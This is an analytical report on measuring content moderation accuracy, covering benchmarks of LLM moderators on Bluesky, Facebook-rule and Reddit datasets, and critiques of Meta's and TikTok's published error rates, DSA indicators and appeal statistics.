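Thomas and colleagues calculated how the disputed labels at Google would limit a model's score. If they were right about every label they disputed, a perfect model would score at most about 92% precision and 98–100% recall. If the allowed comments that lacked context were also violations, the limit on precision would fall to about 81%. The best prompt for Google's PaLM 2 model reached 86% precision on harassment, and the disputed labels could account for up to half of its apparent false positives.

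### What different tests can show

The way researchers choose posts and attach labels to them determines what a score can reveal.

| Test design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels without a stated policy | Whether a model agrees with the people who wrote the labels | Whether it can apply a policy |
| Labels tied to a stated policy | Whether it gives the answers the policy requires | Whether it used the policy or would have given the same answers anyway |
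| Posts similar to known violations | How well it does near the line | How often it errs on an ordinary feed |
| The same content before and after an edit to one rule | Whether its verdict depends on that rule | How well it applies the rest of the policy |

Majumdar and colleagues sampled near known violations by taking the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts most similar to those Bluesky had labelled as harmful. The study that deleted the rule that the content broke, then asked models to judge the content again, used a rule edit. A platform gets a similar test whenever it changes its policy. Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set under the new policy, and the items whose labels change show what the revision did.

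Researchers can also keep every annotator's answer instead of choosing a single correct one. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses a hate speech dataset with individual ratings. It treats the quarter of items with the most disagreement as contested and tests whether models can identify them. This avoids marking a model wrong on a question that divides people, but the disagreement may come from careless annotators as well as from difficult posts.

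An older dataset, *HateModerate*, shows how hard it is to tie labels to a policy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateModerate*, set out to test whether hate speech detectors followed the 41 rules that Facebook published in November 2022. They recruited 28 graduate students in computer science and built the dataset in six steps:

1. Students searched existing datasets for hateful texts that matched each rule.
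2. Where they found too few, they wrote more or generated them with GPT-3. For the rule against advertising treatments to change people's sexual orientation, the search had found only three.
3. Other students checked each match and removed a text if even one of them objected.
4. Software retrieved the non-hateful texts that most resembled the hateful ones.
5. GPT-3 and the researchers added more non-hateful texts.
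6. Students checked that these texts were related to the rule. In a further check, GPT-4 and one annotator sorted them by type, and the researchers removed about 3.6% as hateful texts with the wrong label.

The result was 7,704 examples. The students agreed 89.6% of the time when checking the hateful texts and 91.2% of the time for the non-hateful texts, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.52 for the hateful texts, compared with 0.81 for the non-hateful texts. As in the kappa table, the gap in alpha comes mostly from chance agreement, which was higher for the hateful texts because the students accepted most of those matches.

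Zheng and colleagues then tested four detectors, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. On average, the detectors missed 34% of the texts that were hateful under Facebook's most severe tier of rules, which covers violence and dehumanising language, and 59% of those that were hateful under its third tier. Most of the detectors missed a call to make women property again. They also wrongly flagged 36% to 52% of the non-hateful texts, depending on the tier.

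These labels are less closely tied to Facebook's policy than they appear, because both the hateful and non-hateful labels came mostly from older datasets with their own definitions. Only GPT-4 and one annotator rechecked the non-hateful labels, so Facebook might still have removed some of those texts. The researchers also discarded a text after a single objection, which removed many of the borderline violations. The non-hateful texts test the policy's boundary better than the violations do, because the researchers chose them for their resemblance to violations.

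The detectors were not given the 41 rules either, so a model with the rules in its prompt might have done much better on the same texts.

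## Error rates measured on posts near the line

A better test than HateModerate would use real posts, give the models the policy, and score easy and hard posts separately. *ModerationBench*, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, comes closest to this. It is the set of Bluesky posts that produced their findings on longer policies and on Llama Guard.

### Four groups of Bluesky posts

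The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million moderation labels from Bluesky's public streams, covering March to December 2025, then drew four groups.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Posts | Violations | Posts on which annotators first disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | From the accounts of verified organisations, such as news media and governments | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
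| Random | At random from all public posts | 1,000 | 2.4% | 31 |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble posts in the moderated group | 988 | 34.6% | 120 |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 1,000 | 83.7% | 163 |

The benchmark approximates borderline content with its near-moderated group. To build this group, the researchers converted the text and image of each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar posts. For each moderated post without a video, they took the closest unlabelled match from a pool of 40 million posts.

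Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They started with a pilot of 100 posts and used it to write a codebook with rules for edge cases. Cohen's kappa for the two labellers was 0.813 overall, but they disagreed about four times as often on near-moderated posts as on random ones.

The paper gives the share of violations among random posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another. The only total that fits all its recall figures is 24 violations in 1,000 posts, so the counts below use 2.4%.

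The table shows precision, recall and F1, in that order, for four general-purpose models that had Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, and for Bluesky's own moderation system.

| System | Random | Near-moderated | Moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.92 |
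| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 / 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Bluesky | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 |

None of these systems flagged any of the safe posts. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, open models that a platform can run on its own hardware, both beat GPT-5.6 Terra on random posts.

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 on random posts is nearly three times Bluesky's. Gemini found 16 of the 24 violations and Bluesky found 3. Bluesky's score is probably a poor measure of how well its moderators judge posts, because some of the missed posts may never have reached a moderator. Its software labels an image only when a commercial classifier gives it a high score, at least 0.90 for sexual activity and 0.96 for self-harm, so it misses many violations but makes few false positives.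 Bluesky has zeros on near-moderated posts because the researchers picked only posts that it had left unlabelled.

### Why F1 is higher near the line

The counts behind Gemini's scores show that posts near the line are harder to judge than random ones, even though all four models have a higher F1 on near-moderated posts. The counts for the last two groups are approximate because the paper gives only rounded rates.

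| Group | Allowed posts wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Violations missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | None to find | 0% |
| Random | 13 of 976 | 1.3% | 8 of 24 | 2% |
| Near-moderated | 74 of 646 | 12% | 44 of 342 | 12% |
| Moderated | 111 of 163 | 68% | 25 of 837 | 14% |

Gemini's false positive rate is more than eight times as high on near-moderated posts as on random ones. (With 27 violations among the random posts instead of 24, it would be about seven times as high.) F1 still rises, because violations are 14 times as common in the near-moderated group. If v is the share of posts that are violations, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

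precision = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

For Gemini this gives

random posts: 0.024 × 0.667 / (0.024 × 0.667 + 0.976 × 0.0133) = 0.55

near-moderated posts: 0.346 × 0.87 / (0.346 × 0.87 + 0.654 × 0.115) = 0.80

The random group has about 41 allowed posts for every violation, so even a low false positive rate produces almost as many wrong flags as right ones. The near-moderated group has only two allowed posts per violation, so a much higher false positive rate lowers precision less.

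If 1,000 posts were all as hard as the near-moderated ones but only 24 were violations, Gemini would catch about 21 of the violations and wrongly flag about 112 allowed posts, giving a precision of 16% and an F1 of 0.27. Recall and false positive rate do not depend on how common violations are, so they are more useful than precision and F1 for judging how a model treats borderline posts.

Gemini's recall was also higher near the line, at 87% compared with 67% on random posts, which accounts for some of the rise in F1. The 67% is imprecise because it is based on only 24 violations. Gemini found 16 of them, which is compatible with a true recall of about 47% to 82%. The near-moderated violations may also be easier to recognise than the random ones, since they resemble content that Bluesky already labels.

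The models' worst results are in the moderated group. Bluesky had labelled 163 posts that the annotators considered acceptable, and the four models flagged about 67% to 75% of them. The F1 of 0.92 does not reflect this, because a model that flagged every post in the group would score 0.91. These 163 posts may be the most borderline in the benchmark, because Bluesky and the annotators disagreed about them. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct, because the annotators judged replies without seeing the thread.

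### How the annotators compare

Gemini's verdict differed from the final label on 12% of near-moderated posts. The two annotators disagreed with each other equally often, but comparing these rates makes Gemini look too reliable, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final answer matches one of them. If all the disagreements were about whether a post was a violation, the average annotator differed from the final label on about 6% of these posts, half as often as Gemini.

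That comparison is also biased, this time in the annotators' favour. Their votes helped decide the final labels, and they had written the codebook's rules for artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism. The models received Bluesky's policy but not the codebook, so the missing rules may account for part of the difference between 6% and 12%.

### Fuller rules and past decisions

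Adding detailed rules and exceptions could roughly halve the number of random posts flagged while changing only 4% or 5% of verdicts, because the models flag so few posts. With the full policy, for example, Gemma flagged about 38 random posts in 1,000.

The details also raised F1 on near-moderated posts, though by less than on random ones, and made the models' labels more similar. The rationale, which explains the principles behind the rules, had a weaker effect. It reduced flagging for most models but increased it for two, and adding it to the details sometimes raised flagging back up slightly. A platform with limited room in its prompt should probably include exceptions before principles.

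Majumdar and colleagues also tried guiding the models with past decisions instead of rules. These prompts kept the short label descriptions and added ten posts for each of Bluesky's nine labels, plus ten safe posts. The best results came from prototypes, the posts closest to the average for their label. The table compares the full policy with prototypes.

| Model | Random violations found, of 24 | Random posts wrongly flagged | Near-moderated F1 |
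|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 → 16 | 13 → 14 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 → 22 | 22 → 49 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 → 21 | 31 → 57 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

Gemini did about equally well with the policy and with prototypes. The other two models found more violations with prototypes, but false positives nearly doubled for one and more than doubled for the other. Prototypes also cost far more because each prompt has to include the example images. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark cost $63 with the policy and about $2,000 with prototypes.

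The posts most similar to the one under review made the worst precedents. Across ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypes and 28.7% with the most similar posts. In many of the extra mistakes, models called harmless posts rude.

The choice of safe examples may explain this, because they came from the accounts of verified organisations, which rarely swear or insult anyone. Crude posts were labelled as violations and polite posts as safe, so a model judging a crude but acceptable joke had no example of crude language that Bluesky allows. The open models also judged each post in three separate calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and any one call could flag it, which gave them extra chances to make a false positive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against precedents in general, and a platform that keeps records of borderline posts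 it decided to allow might get better results.

### When models disagree about a rule

The researchers asked the models to quote the policy text that supported each decision on the moderated posts, to see which parts of the policy they relied on. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma never quoted 50.3%, Qwen never quoted 47.5%, and 40.1% were never quoted by either. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5.6 were similar.

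Most of the unused rules were in Bluesky's rationale. The models mostly used the label definitions and a few of the rationale's rules about safety and respect for others. This need not mean they missed anything important, because the rationale also covers copyright, phishing and ban evasion, which have little to do with the nine labels used to choose the posts.

The quotations are more informative where two models disagreed. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness and Qwen tended to quote the exceptions. They disagreed about how broadly the exceptions apply, as did the two readers of the forum post about Dan. On the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie", Gemma quoted the ban on glorifying violence, and Qwen quoted the allowance for provocative political opinion.

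Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, choosing either model, both or neither. They agreed with a kappa of only 0.27, and with a kappa of 0.25 on which model had quoted better support from the policy. When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision 40% of the time.

These values are much lower than the benchmark's overall kappa of 0.813, but they come from a sample of only posts where two capable models had disagreed. The question was also harder, with four possible answers instead of two. Still, if people who wrote the codebook cannot agree on which model was right, the benchmark cannot reliably rank models on such posts.

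### Specialised models on the same posts

The benchmark also tested Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, a policy-following model from Mistral. The researchers compared each with a general-purpose model they describe as its base. The false positive rates below are derived from the share of posts each model flagged.

| Model | Random F1 | Near-moderated F1 | Near-moderated recall | Near-moderated false positive rate | Safe posts flagged |
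|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 16% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 14% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 26% | 2% |
| Shieldstral | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 48% | 7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 32% | 2% |

Both specialised models did worse overall than their general-purpose counterparts. Llama Guard missed about half the near-moderated violations, including many targeted insults that count as rude under Bluesky's policy. It made fewer false positives than Llama 4 on near-moderated posts, so a platform that cared mainly about not removing acceptable posts might still prefer it for posts near the line. On random posts, it missed more violations and made more false positives than Llama 4.

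Shieldstral caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged almost half the allowed near-moderated posts and a third of the allowed random ones. The test procedure may be partly responsible. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per type of violation, and flagged the post if any answer scored above the default threshold of 0.5. If each question had a 4% chance of producing a false positive, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

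1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%

A model that was fairly accurate on each question could therefore do badly on the whole post, and a higher threshold might have helped. Shieldstral also has 3 billion parameters while Mistral Small 3.2 has 24 billion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of special training from that of size. Llama Guard kept missing rude posts even with Bluesky's definition in the prompt, which is better evidence that training on a fixed set of categories makes a model hard to adapt to a new policy.

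### How close the posts are to the line

A post can resemble a violation without being borderline. If Bluesky labelled one explicit photograph and missed another, the second would enter the near-moderated group even though it clearly violates the policy. Two posts can also share most of their words when one clearly breaks a rule and the other clearly does not. The 12% false positive rate therefore averages over hard and easy posts, and the rate on the hard ones alone is probably higher.

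The labels are also limited because the annotators were researchers, not expert moderators, and judged each post without its thread or linked pages. The reconstructed rules given to the models were uneven. Claude Sonnet turned the image classifier's manual into policy points, but the manual does not cover rudeness, intolerance or threats, so for these labels the researchers added only a few phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The models therefore had the least guidance on the three labels that caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

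### Fast models and matched pairs

In a follow-up, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models of a newer kind, Jev and Laya, on this benchmark and four others. System One models read ordinary text, including rules and examples, but return a choice, a probability or a score directly instead of writing an answer. They are named after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

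For the Bluesky posts, both models received a caption in place of each image and judged whether the post was safe without seeing any policy text. Jev classified 84.0% of the 3,689 posts correctly, with an F1 of 0.73. Adding the five most similar posts from the benchmark, with their human labels, raised Jev's accuracy to 86.7% and its F1 to 0.79. It also raised Laya's accuracy from 46.5% to 66.0%, still below the 70% a model would get by calling every post safe.

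Similar precedents helped here, whereas they had caused more false positives in the original experiments. One difference is that these precedents included acceptable posts of every kind in the benchmark. The benchmark's structure may also have made the task easier. Posts from verified organisations resemble one another and are all safe, while most posts resembling the moderated group's are violations, so the precedents can reveal which group a post came from. Without precedents, switching to a different captioning model raised Jev's accuracy to 86.8%, a gain about as large as the one from adding precedents.

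Mazzoni and Failla report only pooled results for the four groups, so their figures do not show how either model does near the line. Pooling Gemini 3.5's counts in the same way gives an F1 of about 0.89, which says nothing about its 68% false positive rate on the acceptable posts that Bluesky had labelled. (Gemini also saw the images and the policy, so its score is not directly comparable with Jev's.)

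The study's other benchmarks are more informative about borderline content. For one of them, HateModerate, the dataset's makers chose allowed texts that resembled violations. Access to the 41 Facebook rules, which the earlier detectors had lacked, solved the problem of missed violations in this test, with Jev missing only 2%. But Jev wrongly flagged about 68% of the allowed texts. When it was also given similar past decisions, it still wrongly flagged about 52%, and it identified the exact rule for 54% of violations, up from 28%.

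PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit comments, pairs each comment that broke a community's rule with one treated as compliant from the same discussion. A model has to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Because half the comments are compliant, always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2's published scores range from 54.1% to 57.7%, and the highest came from a version that also saw the surrounding discussion.

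With a high reasoning setting and given only the comment, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 41% of the violations and wrongly flagged 31% of the compliant comments. Jev scored 48.4% with the rules alone and 53.6% with the rules and past decisions from the same community. Its score rose to 58.3% when it could choose only among rules that appeared in those decisions, but mainly because it cleared more comments, and it named the right rule for only 27% of violations in that setting.

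Matched pairs are a stricter test than random posts, since a model can't succeed just by recognising that a discussion is heated. But a comment may still not contain enough evidence to judge it. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on pairs about civility but 44% on pairs about reposts, where a model can't tell from the comment's text alone whether someone has posted the same thing before. The near-chance average is therefore partly due to missing information, not only poor judgement.

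### Scoring contested posts separately

Another way to find posts near the line is to look for ones that human raters disagree on. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on text-only Bluesky posts. For rudeness, they used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled ones. Two of the researchers also rated every post. The models agreed with Bluesky's decision on 84–89% of the posts. Where Bluesky and both researchers agreed, the models caught 95–98% of the rude posts and cleared 91–96% of the others.

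The paper does not give a score for the posts that split the human raters, but its figures allow an estimate. The three pairs of raters disagreed on 8%, 15% and 17% of posts. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the raters must have split on about (8 + 15 + 17) / 2 = 20% of the posts. Combining this with the models' agreement with each rater suggests that the models went against the majority on roughly one in eight to one in four of the split posts, depending on the model, compared with about 4% to 7% of the unanimous posts. Rounding makes the estimate for the split posts rough, but the error rate was probably several times as high on those posts as on the unanimous ones.

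These models had a one-sentence definition of rudeness and none of the exceptions, so a fuller policy might have narrowed the difference. Microsoft's content filter also blocked 136 of the posts sent to GPT-5, and the researchers counted each block as a GPT-5 verdict of "rude".

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect label each comment as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. Models made more of their errors on those comments, but the kind of error depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra, given the annotators' definition of sexism, flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. AraBERT, a much smaller model trained on the annotators' labels, missed implied sexism.

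The two models had similar macro-F1 scores, 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for AraBERT. A platform comparing only those scores would miss that GPT-5.6 Terra tends to remove acceptable comments while AraBERT tends to leave sexist ones up. GPT-5.6 Terra also had the highest false positive rate of the four main models on Bluesky's random and near-moderated posts, so its strictness does not seem specific to Arabic.

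Training on disagreement does not necessarily make a model better at judging contested posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 43% of the annotator disagreement in HateXplain was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Three small classifiers did poorly on those posts. One of them learned from each annotator's labels separately, and it was less confident in its wrong answers but no more accurate.

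Disagreement among raters is only an indirect sign that a post is close to a rule's boundary. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a more direct method on 50,000 posts from the platform RedNotes about hostility between men and women, labeled by 20 expert moderators. When the researchers revised the policy's exceptions, the correct label changed for 10,000 of the posts but not for the other 40,000. Errors on the 10,000 would show that a model missed the revision, and new errors on the 40,000 would show that it applied the revision too broadly.

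## Error rates that platforms report

Meta's and TikTok's published figures on their own moderation cover far more decisions than any benchmark, but they average clear and borderline posts together. Meta's figures are the most relevant here because the company is giving language models much of the work that its human reviewers used to do.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower because it divides the same mistakes by everything people posted, most of which no reviewer would consider removing. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion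 items would be 200 million wrongful removals.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), these systems use large language models. Meta promised to deploy them only once they consistently did better than its current methods, and it gave some early test results:

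- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- They helped to cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

Two of these results concern fraud and impersonation, where the hard part is spotting a deception. They are weak evidence about error rates for harassment or hateful conduct, where a decision more often depends on a policy exception or the author's intent.

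Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns the "most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions" to people. Its examples are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, which are high-stakes but not necessarily borderline. Meta does not explain who would judge a borderline case with low stakes, such as the possible insult about Dan.

By June, the change was happening faster than "the next few years" had suggested. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already taken over half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Older software already handled many posts without a reviewer, so the requests that still went to people probably included a disproportionate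 number of borderline posts.

The Financial Times's sources said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, but Meta denied this. Some employees thought the company was moving too quickly and had too few ways to measure performance. Meta rejected that too, and pointed to its test results.

### What 13% and 10% leave out

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement to the Guardian in which Meta repeated those results. According to Meta, the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations.

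Meta did not give the starting error rate. A 13% reduction takes a 2% error rate to 1.7%, but a 30% error rate only to 26%. For a rough idea of scale, suppose that human reviewers have the 90% precision Meta reported for Facebook as a whole. Of every 1,000 posts they remove, 900 are violations and 100 are not. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer mistakes, the model removes 990 violations and 87 acceptable posts:

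precision = 990 / (990 + 87) = 92%

About one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

If the human reviewers and the models judged the same posts, the reviewers found at most 1/1.1, or 91%, of the violations, because the models found 10% more than the reviewers did and cannot have found more than all of them.

An average also hides differences between kinds of content. If the 60% reduction in mistakes on sexual solicitation belongs to the same average as the 13%, some other areas must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have become worse. The same could be true of borderline posts within a single area. In this invented example, people and a model each judge 10,000 posts, with 1,000 violations among the clear posts and 300 among the borderline ones.

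| | Human reviewers | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 clear posts: wrongly removed | 60 | 27 | −55% |
| 9,000 clear posts: violations found | 850 | 970 | +14% |
| 1,000 borderline posts: wrongly removed | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| 1,000 borderline posts: violations found | 150 | 130 | −13% |
| All posts: wrongly removed | 100 | 87 | −13% |
| All posts: violations found | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

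The totals match both of Meta's percentages, even though the model removes more acceptable content and misses more violations on borderline posts. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta, but the published averages would look the same if it had. Only separate figures for borderline posts could rule it out.

The mix of posts can also distort later comparisons. Suppose the platform in the example gives all the clear posts to the model and only the borderline ones to its reviewers. The share of the reviewers' removals that are wrong would rise from 9% (100 of 1,100) to 21% (40 of 190), even though the reviewers had become no worse at judging posts.

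Reported error rates also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" probably means a departure from an expert's decision. Where the policy leaves a case open, the error rate then measures how often the models depart from the experts' preferences. According to heise online, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. That may have taught them the experts' unwritten habits. Matching those habits would be useful to Meta but would not show that the models can apply a policy from its text.

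People also label the samples behind Meta's public figures. Meta acknowledges that they sometimes make mistakes on its precision samples, and it may have two people review a sample and a third settle disagreements. Changes in labelling can have a large effect. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that included adult nudity or sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to reviewer training and new workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. A labelling change with that large an effect could easily outweigh a 13% difference in a model test.

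Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models enforce the rules and label the samples used for this measurement, violations that they tend to miss could be left out of both the removals and the estimate of what remains.

It is also unclear which model the percentages describe. Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Yet the company gave the same two percentages in June and November, and in November it attributed them to its "latest tests".

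### What employees and reporters describe

Meta employees interviewed by the Guardian in November 2026 gave a very different account. As Harrison Dupré retells it, they said the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and others no longer existed. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake in a highly nuanced case.

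These accounts cannot establish an error rate, because employees hear about the mistakes that people complain about, and staff whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to be critical. But they describe cases that are not visible in an average. Meta's systems could make fewer mistakes overall but more on nuanced posts in, say, Amharic. Meta's reply that its systems do better on average and that users can appeal does not rule this out.

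Reuters' August 2026 investigation has limited relevance to moderation. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes its subject, Project OT, as a plan to replace work across the company with AI agents. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May but cancelled planning for a second round. According to its internal data, code changes to its platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%.

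Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta confirmed the plan but said the 60% applied to scenarios for certain teams, which it declined to name. The investigation supports the employees' account of a company under pressure to automate quickly, but its figures do not measure moderation errors. They are still a reason for caution about internal measures of success, because the volume of code grew much faster than the improvements users received.

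### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to describe their automated moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which those platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025.

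The language breakdown could help test the employees' complaint about languages other than English, at least for those spoken in the EU. It would not isolate borderline posts, because a figure for German would still average over clear and difficult posts.

TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. The trade news site Global Dating Insights reports that in the second half, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. The table also includes Meta's figures, which are worldwide and are not DSA indicators.

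| Platform | Period | Reported figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | July–September 2025, worldwide | More than 90% | Removals that were correct |
| Instagram | July–September 2025, worldwide | More than 87% | Removals that were correct |
| TikTok | January–June 2025, EU | 99.2% | Accuracy of its moderation systems |
| TikTok | July–December 2025, EU | 97.6% | Automated decisions that later checks confirmed |

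TikTok's 97.6% accuracy covers only decisions that software made alone, so it doesn't show that TikTok moderates four times as accurately as Facebook. If TikTok automates the clear cases and sends the rest to people, its automated accuracy will be high partly because it excludes the hard cases. The figure also depends on how TikTok checked the decisions. A random sample of automated decisions would give a fair estimate, but counting every decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it would overstate accuracy.

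The apparent decline in TikTok's accuracy is also hard to interpret. The implied error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, but the later report counted comments for the first time. Comments are often short and depend on the conversation around them, so including them could lower average accuracy even if the systems had not changed.

At this scale, even a small error rate means many wrong removals. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, about 98 million of them (94.1%) automatically. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, as in the previous half-year, TikTok's software took down more than 2 million acceptable items. The number of human moderators covering the EU had fallen by 41% since October 2024, to 3,738.

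The precision figures all exclude violations that stayed up, so a system that acts only on obvious cases, as Bluesky's does, can still score well.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals give some decisions a second review, but reversal rates can misstate a platform's error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users appeal 100 of the removals, including 40 of the wrongful ones. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, the platform reverses 40% of the appealed decisions and 4% of all its removals, while the true error rate is 10%.

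Platforms' own totals are also imperfect measures of error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that people cannot appeal some decisions because of extreme safety concerns. Meta's count of restored posts includes posts restored because circumstances changed, as well as mistakes that Meta found without an appeal. A low number of appeals may also mean that appealing is difficult. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

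The DSA also lets users in the EU take a dispute to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026, Euronews), far fewer than the 104 million items that TikTok alone removed in six months.

In its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe said that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platforms. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, the centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform in some of these cases, and ruled for the user by default in others because the platform did not send the content. The default rulings do not show whether the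 platform had judged the post correctly.

Appeals are more useful for finding particular kinds of error. If a platform keeps restoring posts on appeal that quote a slur to condemn it, its reviewers or models are probably misapplying the exception for counter-speech. The Appeals Centre also hears complaints about content a platform left up, so its cases can reveal missed violations, which precision figures don't measure.

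Reversals on appeal are a good measure of errors only if the second judgement is reasonably independent of the first. Meta has said that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it has made no similar commitment for appeals about single posts. If a model removes a post and a similar model reviews the appeal, both may make the same mistake. Reversals would then become rarer even if the original decisions were no better.

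### Calls for outside scrutiny

In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. The EFF now accepts that automation will last, and its emphasis has moved to holding platforms accountable for the results. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the first of two EFF posts from July, revisits the 2020 argument. York and McSherry's second post, *Accountability Must Keep Pace*, begins with leaked evidence of mistakes by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content.

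The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, has been more hopeful about the new systems. In March its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and spare people from reviewing disturbing material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Meta has since given averages of 13% and 10%, which are much less detailed than the results the co-chairs asked for.

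On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced a study of language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit them, but it reports no findings. The Board has had early access to Meta's system and could examine its borderline decisions more closely than outside researchers can. That access is confidential, so the eventual report may not include error rates.

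## Training and prompting methods that improve policy application

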